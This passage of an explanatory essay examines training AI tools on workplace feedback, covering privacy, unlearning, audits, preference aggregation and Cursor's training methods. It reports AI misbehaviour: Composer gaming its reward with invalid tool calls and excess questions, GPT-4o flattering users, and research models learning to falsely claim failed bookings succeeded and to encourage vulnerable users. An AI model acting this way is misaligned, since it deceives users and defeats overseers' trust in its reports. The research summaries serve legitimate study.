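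Members of Congress had warned in October that someone could identify individuals or small groups by combining messages with crew bases and job histories. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026), asked the companies to exclude emails and chats containing flight attendants' information, but the settlement didn't go that far.

Google's promise not to re-identify anyone does not bind someone who steals the data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data when a dataset is "copied, licensed or breached". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the experiments on identifying people from text support him. The independent reviewer could be the most valuable safeguard if it tries to identify people in the data rather than just checking that their names are gone.

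Stronger cleaning could also make the archive less useful, a problem experts raised in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*. The links between records that make the archive valuable for training agents also help to identify people. The agreed safeguards should prevent most accidental exposure, but someone determined could probably still identify employees with long email histories and unusual jobs.

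### Know-how without names

Even if nobody could trace a record to Denise, the patient or the clinics, the vendor's model could still give a rival chain her tip about phoning the branch. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a note from the law firm Venable, warns that de-identified data can still contain confidential or valuable information.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) show how much know-how can pass between models in this way. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, only the markers that come before a user's message. It responded with invented exchanges, many very close to its training examples. They trained a smaller model on about 930,000 of these exchanges. This model scored 78.5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 73.8% for one trained on the original data. It did worse at following instructions,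 scoring 50.3% compared with 66.2%. The attack requires control over the markers, which users of closed models normally don't have.

Some privacy techniques protect a firm's secrets. A rule that drops phrases used by fewer than 20 customers would remove Denise's tip, and differential privacy applied to whole firms would limit how much the model could learn from the clinics alone. Neither protects a skill that many workers share. If 5,000 support agents at 300 firms know how to calm an angry customer, a model can learn this from all of them while revealing almost nothing about any one of them. Differential privacy is designed to allow this kind of learning, so the agents could lose work to the model even if none of their secrets were revealed.

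A private model, which serves only one customer, reduces the risk of disclosure. But Venable notes that it may cost more and that the customer may miss improvements learned from other customers. A private model also doesn't resolve the worker's claim, because her employer now has a model trained on her skill.

### Taking data back after training

Before training, a vendor can easily delete a worker's chats if it still has the list matching names to codes. If it has destroyed the list and pooled the text, the worker is harder to identify, but the vendor no longer knows which sentences to remove. Good anonymisation can therefore make withdrawal impossible, so people need the chance to refuse before the vendor pools their data.

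After training, the vendor can remove the chats' influence by retraining the model from an earlier version that was not trained on them. To reduce the retraining needed, it could, for example, divide the data into ten parts in advance, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. A deletion request would then require retraining only one of the ten models, although the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on everything. A vendor that keeps each customer's training in a separate add-on can delete that add-on instead.

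Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. One method continues training the model to make the unwanted text less probable. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the model may still hold information that it no longer gives in its answers. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied private facts that models had learned but didn't necessarily reveal when asked. Fine-tuning six models on guesses written by a language model, without any of the real private data, increased the recoverable share of private associations by 6 to 21 percentage points. An attacker needs to be able to fine-tune the model, so the danger is greatest when a developer releases it openly or lets customers adapt it. A vendor that claims to have deleted data by unlearning should therefore test whether further training brings it back.

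### An audit that could settle the matter

An independent auditor could start by trying to re-identify workers from de-identified data. It would recruit perhaps 500 volunteers, process their records in the usual way and give them to two groups of testers. One group would have only the web and current AI agents, and the other would also have what a manager knows, such as staff lists and shifts. The auditor would publish how many workers each group identified and how often it was wrong, with separate figures for small teams and unusual jobs. If the second group could identify 40% of workers in teams of fewer than five, the vendor shouldn't call those workers' data anonymous, even if the overall figure were 3%.

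To test the model, the auditor could write 2,000 sentences containing invented details, such as false refund codes, and add a random half to the training data. After training, an attacker would try to tell which half the model had seen. Random guessing would get about 50% right. If the vendor promises ε = 1 for each sentence, the attacker should average at most about 73%, since the limit is e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A score of 90% would show that the promise was false. A score near 50% would be reassuring but wouldn't prove the promise true, because a better attacker might score higher.

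The auditor could then ask the vendor to delete 500 of the planted sentences, fine-tune the model as Li and colleagues did, and check whether any reappear. A model retrained without those sentences would provide the comparison.

To check whether a shared model contains a firm's know-how, the auditor could train one version of the model with the firm's data and one without, then ask both versions questions that the firm's staff answer unusually well. If only the version trained with the data gives the firm's answers, the firm's know-how has entered the shared model, however well the vendor has hidden the names.

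## How much does workplace feedback improve models?

The more feedback data improves a model, the stronger the vendor's reason to collect it and the stronger Denise's claim to payment. Vendors therefore have mixed motives when they describe the data's value. A vendor defending an opt-out default has reason to call its customers' data essential. If a union then asked for payment, the vendor would probably reply that no single correction makes much difference. Both claims could be true, since the data could be essential as a whole even if each correction adds little.

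Few companies have published measurements. GitHub, for example, reported higher acceptance rates but gave no figures. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has described its methods and results in more detail.

### Training on the Tab key

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a large number of acceptances and rejections without asking programmers to rate the suggestions.

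*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains on feedback data. Cursor wanted to reduce bad suggestions because they distract programmers. Sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, so it is best to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

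In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 if she rejects it, and gets nothing if it shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore scores 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model scores highest by showing only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor could raise that threshold to 50% by making the reward and the penalty 0.5 each. By choosing these numbers, the vendor decides for everyone how many interruptions one useful suggestion is worth. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

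This kind of training works properly only with suggestions from the version of the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version, see which suggestions users accept, and train again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. A vendor that works this way needs a constant supply of feedback, and last year's logs are much less useful to it. That gives customers some bargaining power, because they can stop sending feedback even if they can't get the old data back.

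Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 303 and reject about 213 fewer than before. Programmers would probably welcome that, but it suggests the feedback mainly taught the model when to show nothing. Cursor didn't publish the number of users or a margin of error.

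### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor also makes Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands when a programmer asks it to. Developers mostly train such models in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor instead trains Composer on its real users. They point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

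The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current model and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests whether anything has become much worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor measured the effect of feedback on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The shorter delay may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. If the 2.28% is a relative change and 800 of every 1,000 edits stayed before, about 818 stay now. This gain is small, but the model had already been through a lot of training, and a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many small gains.

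The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Composer uses tools for tasks such as reading files, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model wrote an invalid tool command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are often useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to finish their work. In this case, though, Cursor's staff noticed the problem in their monitoring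 and had to change the reward by hand, since users' reactions didn't correct it automatically.

Feedback is also only one of the things that can improve a model. *Composer 2.5 Upgrade Improves AI Coding Performance And Long-Running Task Execution* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Cursor built the next version of Composer on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor attributed the improvement to larger-scale training, more advanced practice environments and new learning methods. An outsider can't tell how much of Composer's ability comes from its users.

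### What a complaint adds

Researchers outside these companies mostly study public collections of chats. One such collection, WildChat, contains conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They weren't necessarily at work, but they complained and rephrased their requests much as Denise does.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such complaints help with training. They took 20,000 conversations in which users seemed dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, sometimes with the complaint in view and sometimes without it. They also had it answer 20,000 randomly chosen requests. They then trained smaller models on the answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 mostly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. These are the scores for one small model, Vicuna-7B, with training data from WildChat:

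| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, without the complaint in view | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same kind of requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to the short questions but worsened its answers to the hard ones in WildBench. This may be because WildBench requests state explicitly what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Simply rewarding answers that users liked and penalising those they disliked did little to improve Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. Praise was also unreliable, since some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused.

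Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose method learns directly from the user's next message, got better results from WildChat without a stronger model. They trained four small models on 14,000 conversations and tested them on general answer quality (AlpacaEval 2.0), on following instructions (IFEval), and on difficult problems, mainly mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2):

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2 |
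|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

All but one of these gains are small, and the model with the large gain got worse at the difficult problems. But nobody had to label the training data or write better answers, so a vendor with millions of stored chats could use the method at little cost beyond the computing.

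Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that earlier researchers underestimated feedback because they relied on AI judges. They gave models flawed answers to revise, with and without a user's complaint. In one kind of flaw, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database was missing the words that limited it to those accounts. In a test using 1,000 real complaints from public chats, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the complaint and 89% of the time with it. A small model's success rate rose from 26% to 53%.

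They then looked at the real cases in which only the revision written with the complaint had solved the problem. An AI judge that compared the large model's two revisions picked the right one 34% of the time. If AI judges often miss improvements that come from complaints, studies that rely on these judges, including Liu and colleagues', may well undervalue feedback.

However, Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured revisions rather than the effects of training. Models unsurprisingly fix a problem more often after someone has pointed it out, but this doesn't show that they will avoid the same mistake with the next user. The automatic check of whether a problem was fixed also agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real chats. The study shows that complaints contain information the models lack, but not how much of that information models retain after training.

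They also found that only 47.9% of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that she is vegan, her feedback is about her own diet and shouldn't change the recipes other people get. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to sort such cases automatically in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system changes the model's default behaviour only for corrections that every good answer would have to respect, and a separate component learns the preferences that suit particular situations.

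Much of Denise's feedback would be hard to sort. "Refunds take ten working days" is true only at her clinics, though it looks like a factual correction. If a shared model learned it as a general fact, the model would mislead patients at every chain with a different policy. The correction is useful to her employer but of very little use to anyone else. Her way of calming an annoyed patient, however, would work at any clinic.

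### Polite customers and bad lessons

Feedback can also make a model worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models do 30 simulated tasks a day and train every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. He varied how the system chose those attempts across 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

Models that judged their own work improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also built a separate program that judged each attempt from the user's reaction. One version classified polite disappointment as satisfaction, such as when a customer thanks the assistant for trying and goes elsewhere. Three of the five runs using that version collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as models that learned from the true results,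 but then they slowly declined because they had too few examples to learn from.

The program did worst on a customer-service test in which the customer could see the conversation but not the company's database. It read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that the customers had thanked the assistant for. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, models that learned from a higher share of failures tended to perform worse at the end (correlation −0.81).

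Kongsilp used simulated customers and models far smaller than those in most workplace tools, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the underlying problem surely does. If the tool wrongly promises a refund in three days, the patient may write back "Great, thank you!" because he can't know about the mistake. Denise can catch it because she knows the policy and can open his account. Her feedback on this point is more valuable than his, which supports the argument that she contributes skill as well as clicks.

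### Reading the mouse

Vendors can't rely on ratings alone, because so few people give them. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of users ever click thumbs up or thumbs down. At that rate, two to six of the clinics' 200 employees would do so.

Chang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that telemetry can fill part of the gap. In it, 59 paid workers asked chatbots 1,336 sets of questions. When a model had only the text of two answers, it predicted which one a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When it also had the worker's mouse and eye movements, it was right 64% of the time. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight language models, and the average improvement in answer quality rose from 0.12 to 0.35 on their scale. Mouse movements were more informative than eye movements, partly because people have to scroll through a long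 answer to read it.

A prediction that is wrong 36% of the time is a poor basis for judging any one answer, but the errors partly cancel out over millions of answers, so vendors have a reason to keep Denise's 94 seconds. The workers in the experiment were asking about topics they didn't know well, so the model learned which answers they liked to read, and some of those answers could have been wrong.

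### Why acceptance isn't the same as good work

Programmers can accept bad suggestions and reject good ones. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's system that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion can be recorded as rejected because the programmer looked away to answer the phone.

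Acceptance rates also don't measure how much work a suggestion saves. A model that only suggested closing brackets would have a very high acceptance rate but save almost no time. A mostly correct draft of a difficult reply may count as a rejection because Denise changed one sentence, even though it saved her five minutes. Cursor tries to address this by including suggestion size in the Tab reward and checking whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

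People also accept suggestions because they are tired, or because a manager has told them to use the tool more. If the clinics set Denise a target of 40 replies a day, she will send more drafts unchanged, and the vendor will record that its model has improved.

The most serious errors may be discovered too late. Suppose Denise doesn't notice the wrong refund time and sends the draft. The system records an acceptance within seconds, but the patient doesn't complain until the fourth day, when his money hasn't arrived. Unless someone connects his complaint to the first reply, the model learns to repeat the mistake. Code has the same problem when a fault appears months later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help if users can tell whether the result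 is right.

Even when users' approval is accurate, it reflects only what they want at that moment, as OpenAI found when it withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT. A better measure for the clinics would be whether the refund arrived when the reply said it would. The support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied used a measure closer to this, because its tool's training data recorded whether agents had solved the customer's problem. Employers usually hold the records of such outcomes, so a vendor that wants the best feedback needs the employer's cooperation as well as its own logs.

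### What vendors could use instead

A vendor could hire people to write corrections. If it paid experienced support agents $30 an hour and each correction took three minutes, a correction would cost $1.50. The Copilot editing model was trained on 17,454 examples, and a set that size would cost about $26,000. Most software companies could afford that, which weakens the claim that they can't improve without their customers' data. But paying people to judge a constant stream of suggestions would be far more expensive. Even at one cent each, judging 400 million suggestions a day would cost $4 million a day, though Cursor probably doesn't need all of them judged. Hired agents also wouldn't know what the clinics' patients ask about this month.

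Paid work doesn't always replace users' data, either. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that paid reviewers are reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. The users get nothing in return, and their prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Synthetic data from a stronger model is often the cheapest option. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random WildChat requests raised another small model, Mistral-7B, from −19.0 to 56.2 on WildBench. Training on answers written with access to users' complaints raised it only to 31.8. A help-desk vendor with its own small model might gain more from a stronger model's answers than from Denise's feedback. But the developers of the best models have no stronger model to copy, and most developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models'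 outputs. Synthetic data also can't supply facts the stronger model lacks, such as the clinics' refund policy.

A third substitute is a simulated workplace, which developers call a reinforcement learning gym. An AI agent practises office tasks in it, such as planning a colleague's birthday celebration, and gets a reward if it succeeds. According to Gizmodo, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on these gyms. An agent can fail thousands of times in a gym without annoying users, and the designers can check the result directly instead of relying on a user's click.

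However, developers build the gyms with data from real companies. A developer could avoid using Denise's data but have an agent practise on the emails of people whose employer went bankrupt. The question of consent then shifts to those workers, who may be even less able to object.

### What buyers pay for work files

The trade in companies' old files gives some idea of how much developers value workplace data. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarises the case of Keelan Miskell, who closed his cryptocurrency start-up this year. He received about $25,000 for its code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its documents and messages. SimpleClosure, which arranged the sale, has handled more than 150 such deals since April.

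Larger companies get larger offers. Mercor offered the start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese business daily 科创板日报. Warmly's founder refused that offer and several similar ones from other buyers. The same report puts this year's deals at Protege, which helps firms sell their data, at $100 million or more, up from about $30 million in the same period last year. Brokers have quoted companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Those quotes are sales pitches, and a company that replied might get much less. Google's price for the Spirit Airlines archive came to less than two cents a message.

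Buyers especially want linked records that show a job from start to finish, like those in Spirit's archive. Nick Heiner, who leads gym building at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and deep enough. Denise's feedback has some of these links, since it connects a complaint to a draft, a correction and perhaps a result.

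An employer that leaves a vendor's data-sharing default on may therefore be giving away something it could have sold. But these prices are weak evidence of how much the data improves a model. They reflect buyers' expectations in a new market where nobody is sure of the right price and a failed start-up will accept almost any offer. They also cover whole archives, most of which isn't feedback on AI. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives.

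### Testing one firm's feedback

A vendor could run such a test on the clinics' feedback. It would train several copies of the same model with the same amount of computing and change only the data. One copy would learn from the feedback of all the vendor's customers, and another from the feedback of all of them except the clinics. A third would replace the clinics' feedback with corrections from hired support agents, and a fourth would replace it with synthetic examples. The vendor should repeat each training run several times, because chance alone can make one copy slightly better than another.

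The vendor would then test the copies on new complaints, both from the clinics and from other chains. Reviewers who know the refund policies would check the replies without knowing which copy wrote each one. After that, the vendor could randomly assign patients' messages to the copies, while staff still check every draft, and record whether patients had to write again about the same problem.

The result would depend on what other data the vendor has. Suppose it has ten customers, and the test gives these invented figures:

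| Feedback used in training | Complaints answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| The clinics only | 82.0% |
| The nine other customers | 83.9% |
| All ten customers | 84.0% |

The clinics' feedback adds 2 percentage points if the vendor has no other feedback, but only 0.1 if it already has feedback from the other nine customers. In a negotiation over payment, the vendor would quote the lower figure and the union the higher one. The Shapley value, a fairer method, averages a customer's contribution over every order in which the ten could have joined. If all ten contributed equally, each would get credit for 0.4 points.

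The smaller figure would also be very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 83.9% and 84.0% at the usual significance level, the vendor would need about 2.1 million complaints for each copy. If the clinics handled 10,000 complaints a day, collecting enough for both copies would take more than a year. Detecting the difference between 80% and 82% would take only about 6,000 complaints per copy. A vendor with thousands of customers therefore can't realistically calculate what it owes each one, but it could measure their combined contribution and bargain over that.

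An employer could more easily find out how much it benefits from the feedback itself. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for single organisations. If their vendor offered something similar, the clinics could use their own complaints to compare a model trained on their staff's feedback with the standard one. If the two performed equally well, the clinics could turn off training on their feedback and lose very little. If their own version was clearly better, they would have good reason to keep the feedback in a private model, and Denise could show her manager a figure for the improvement.

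## Whose preferences do models learn from workplace feedback?

A model can improve on average while getting worse for some of its users. Denise may want drafts that explain the refund policy in full, while agents at a large call centre may prefer two sentences they can check quickly. If a vendor trains one model for both, standard training methods give more weight to whoever sends more feedback.

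### How choices become scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score, r, and the chance that someone prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

If X and Y have equal scores, X has a 50% chance of being chosen over Y. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. If X wins a share p of its comparisons with Y, the best-fitting lead is ln(p / (1 − p)).

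The formula has no term for who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, points out that pooling everyone's ratings produces a reward model that fits an average rater who doesn't match any real person.

In an invented example, 40 call-centre agents and 60 people at small clinics compare a two-sentence reply to a patient with a fuller one. The agents prefer the shorter reply 90% of the time, while the people at clinics prefer it only 20% of the time. Each agent makes six comparisons and each person at a clinic makes one, so the agents supply 240 of the 300 ratings.

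| What the developer counts | Group A's share | How often X wins | X's score compared with Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% | 1.15 higher |
| People | 40% | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48% | 0.08 lower |

X stays ahead as long as group A supplies more than about 43% of the ratings, so a change in that share can reverse the result even if nobody changes their mind.

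Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which the chance of an answer after training is proportional to its earlier chance multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the model was equally likely to write X or Y before training, β is 5 and X's score is 1.15 higher, the trained model would write X 99.7% of the time. Group B, which supplied a fifth of the ratings, would almost never see the reply it prefers.

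With more than two replies, the scores also depend on which replies the tool produces. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the short reply to the full one, so the short reply scores higher. The tool then produces a wordier copy of the full reply, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. The full reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and 100% with the copy, for an average of 70%. The short reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the full reply now scores higher.

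With enough comparisons of every pair, and no limits on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by this average. The full reply now comes first, although most people still prefer the short one. Halpern and colleagues identify this method as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that favours answers few people object to. Its critics complain that it rewards blandness. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce raters' disagreements to the majority's choice. Here, that step, which an engineer might think of as tidying the data, would put the short reply back on top.

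### Who supplies the feedback

The vendors' defaults and exemptions affect who ends up in the training data:

| People | Likely weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscribers | High | GitHub and Anthropic may train on their data unless they opt out |
| Vendors' own staff | High | GitHub draws on data from Microsoft's employees and plans to add its own |
| Firms on cheaper plans | High | Atlassian shares more of their data by default and lets them refuse less |
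| Frequent raters and heavy users | High | Pooled training counts ratings, not people |
| Exempt enterprises and people who opt out | Low or none | They use the product but contribute little or nothing |
| Patients and others who never touch the tool | None directly | They have no button to click |

A few people can dominate the explicit feedback. If only six of the clinics' employees use the thumb buttons, and one clicks 20 times a day while the other five click once each, she supplies 80% of the ratings. Implicit feedback comes from many more people, but someone who accepts 100 suggestions a day still counts 100 times as much as someone who accepts one.

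The exemptions can also skew what models learn. If vendors leave out American clinics because of health-privacy law, a shared help-desk model may learn how to apologise mostly from hotels and online shops. Offering a voucher might please a hotel guest but wouldn't suit someone worried about a blood test. Programmers at a bank may want more error checks in their code than someone building a game at the weekend, but banks usually buy the plans whose data GitHub leaves out.

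Opting out of sharing feedback therefore has a drawback that isn't disclosed in privacy settings. If cautious people opt out more often than others, the model learns less from them, and they may later have to use it at work. An individual can still reasonably opt out, since one person's feedback has almost no effect. But if a whole profession opts out, the vendor will build that profession's tool from other people's preferences.

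Developers rarely publish the make-up of the feedback they train on, so outsiders have to guess from studies of who uses the products. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written with outside economists, found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work. Among adults who had given their age, those under 26 sent nearly half of the messages. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) linked about 37% of Claude conversations to computing and mathematical work, although only about 3% of American workers had such jobs.

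These figures are more than a year old and measure use rather than feedback. Programmers might rate answers less often than other people, or the developers might adjust for how many of their users are programmers. But if feedback roughly follows use, ChatGPT learns a lot from young people asking about their private lives and Claude learns a lot from programmers, and neither group has much in common with the staff of a clinic's help desk.

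### The worker, the employer and the patient

Even a vendor that counted every worker equally would have to decide what makes a reply good. Denise, her employer and the patient might judge three drafts like this:

| Draft | Denise | The clinics' speed target | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund within three days | Rejects it because it is wrong | Good, because it is quick to send | Pleased until the fourth day |
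| Explains the ten-day wait and suggests phoning the branch | Prefers it | Poor, because she has to check his account | Best, because he knows what to do |
| Links to a general page about refunds | Tempting at the end of a shift | Best, because it takes ten seconds | Worst, because he has to write again |

If the vendor trains on acceptances, it learns a mixture of the first two opinions. It can't easily separate them, since Denise may accept the third draft only because she is behind on her target.

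The vendor also has a commercial reason to favour the employer's measure. The clinics choose and pay for the tool, probably after looking at figures such as replies per hour. A model that raises those figures will be easier to sell, even if Denise finds it irritating and patients have to write twice.

The employer's measure can still serve patients' interests. If Denise spends 20 minutes perfecting one reply, other patients wait longer. Her own preference can also conflict with a patient's, since a draft that discourages further questions would make her afternoon easier. But sometimes she is the only one protecting the patient. For example, she may reject a draft that offers him a discount on his next test instead of the refund he is owed, when the clinics might have been happy to send it.

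A vendor could keep the three judgements apart by recording Denise's rating, the time she took and whether the patient had to write again. It would still have to choose how much each one counts, but the clinics could see that choice and argue about it.

### How thumbs-up data helped to make ChatGPT flatter people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used feedback, the model's memory of past chats and how recent its data was. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward in training.

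OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse, though OpenAI didn't claim that it was the only cause.

In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main measure and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. Users behave the same way in both cases, and the result changes only because the developer gives their ratings more weight.

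OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off to some expert testers, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that a model had to pass before release. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back a model that behaved badly even if users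 rated it well.

The episode matters even for employers whose contracts keep their staff's chats out of training, because the model still learns from other people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A manager who asks the same model to assess a weak business plan could get an answer shaped partly by ratings from people who wanted comfort.

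### Models that learn whom to mislead

More worryingly, a model might learn to treat people differently according to how easily it can please them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

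One of their four settings resembles customer service. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions an error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In other cases it carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

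In another setting, simulated users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. The model learned to recognise this 2% from clues in their background and encouraged them, while it kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A group that supplies 2% of the feedback has almost no influence when everyone gets the same answer. But if the model can tell users apart, even a tiny group can shape the answers its members receive. Those answers may harm them while the model's average scores still look fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the change, even when every simulated user had rewarded the bad behaviour.

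At the clinics, a tool might learn that Denise checks refund times and that a colleague in his first week doesn't. If it is rewarded when workers accept its drafts, it could write careful drafts for Denise and confident ones for him. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to each of them. A workplace tool, by contrast, may have months of a worker's chats, and perhaps her job title.

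Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed the settings so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. Their main model was far weaker than the ones employers buy now, though larger models of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems. The experiments show that training on feedback can make a safety-trained model behave badly without anyone intending it, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products.

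### Rules that outrank feedback

Developers have a good answer to part of this concern, because they do more than train on whatever users like. They can remove harmful examples, combine feedback with other signals and write rules that take priority over users' approval.

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on October 29, 2026, is a public description of the rules the company wants its models to follow. OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models give instructions within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't take a side merely because the user seems to favor it.

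Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they hadn't fully anticipated. OpenAI's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but shouldn't treat its guess about the person's regrets as their decision. In Denise's job, that would mean warning her about a harsh reply and still letting her send it.

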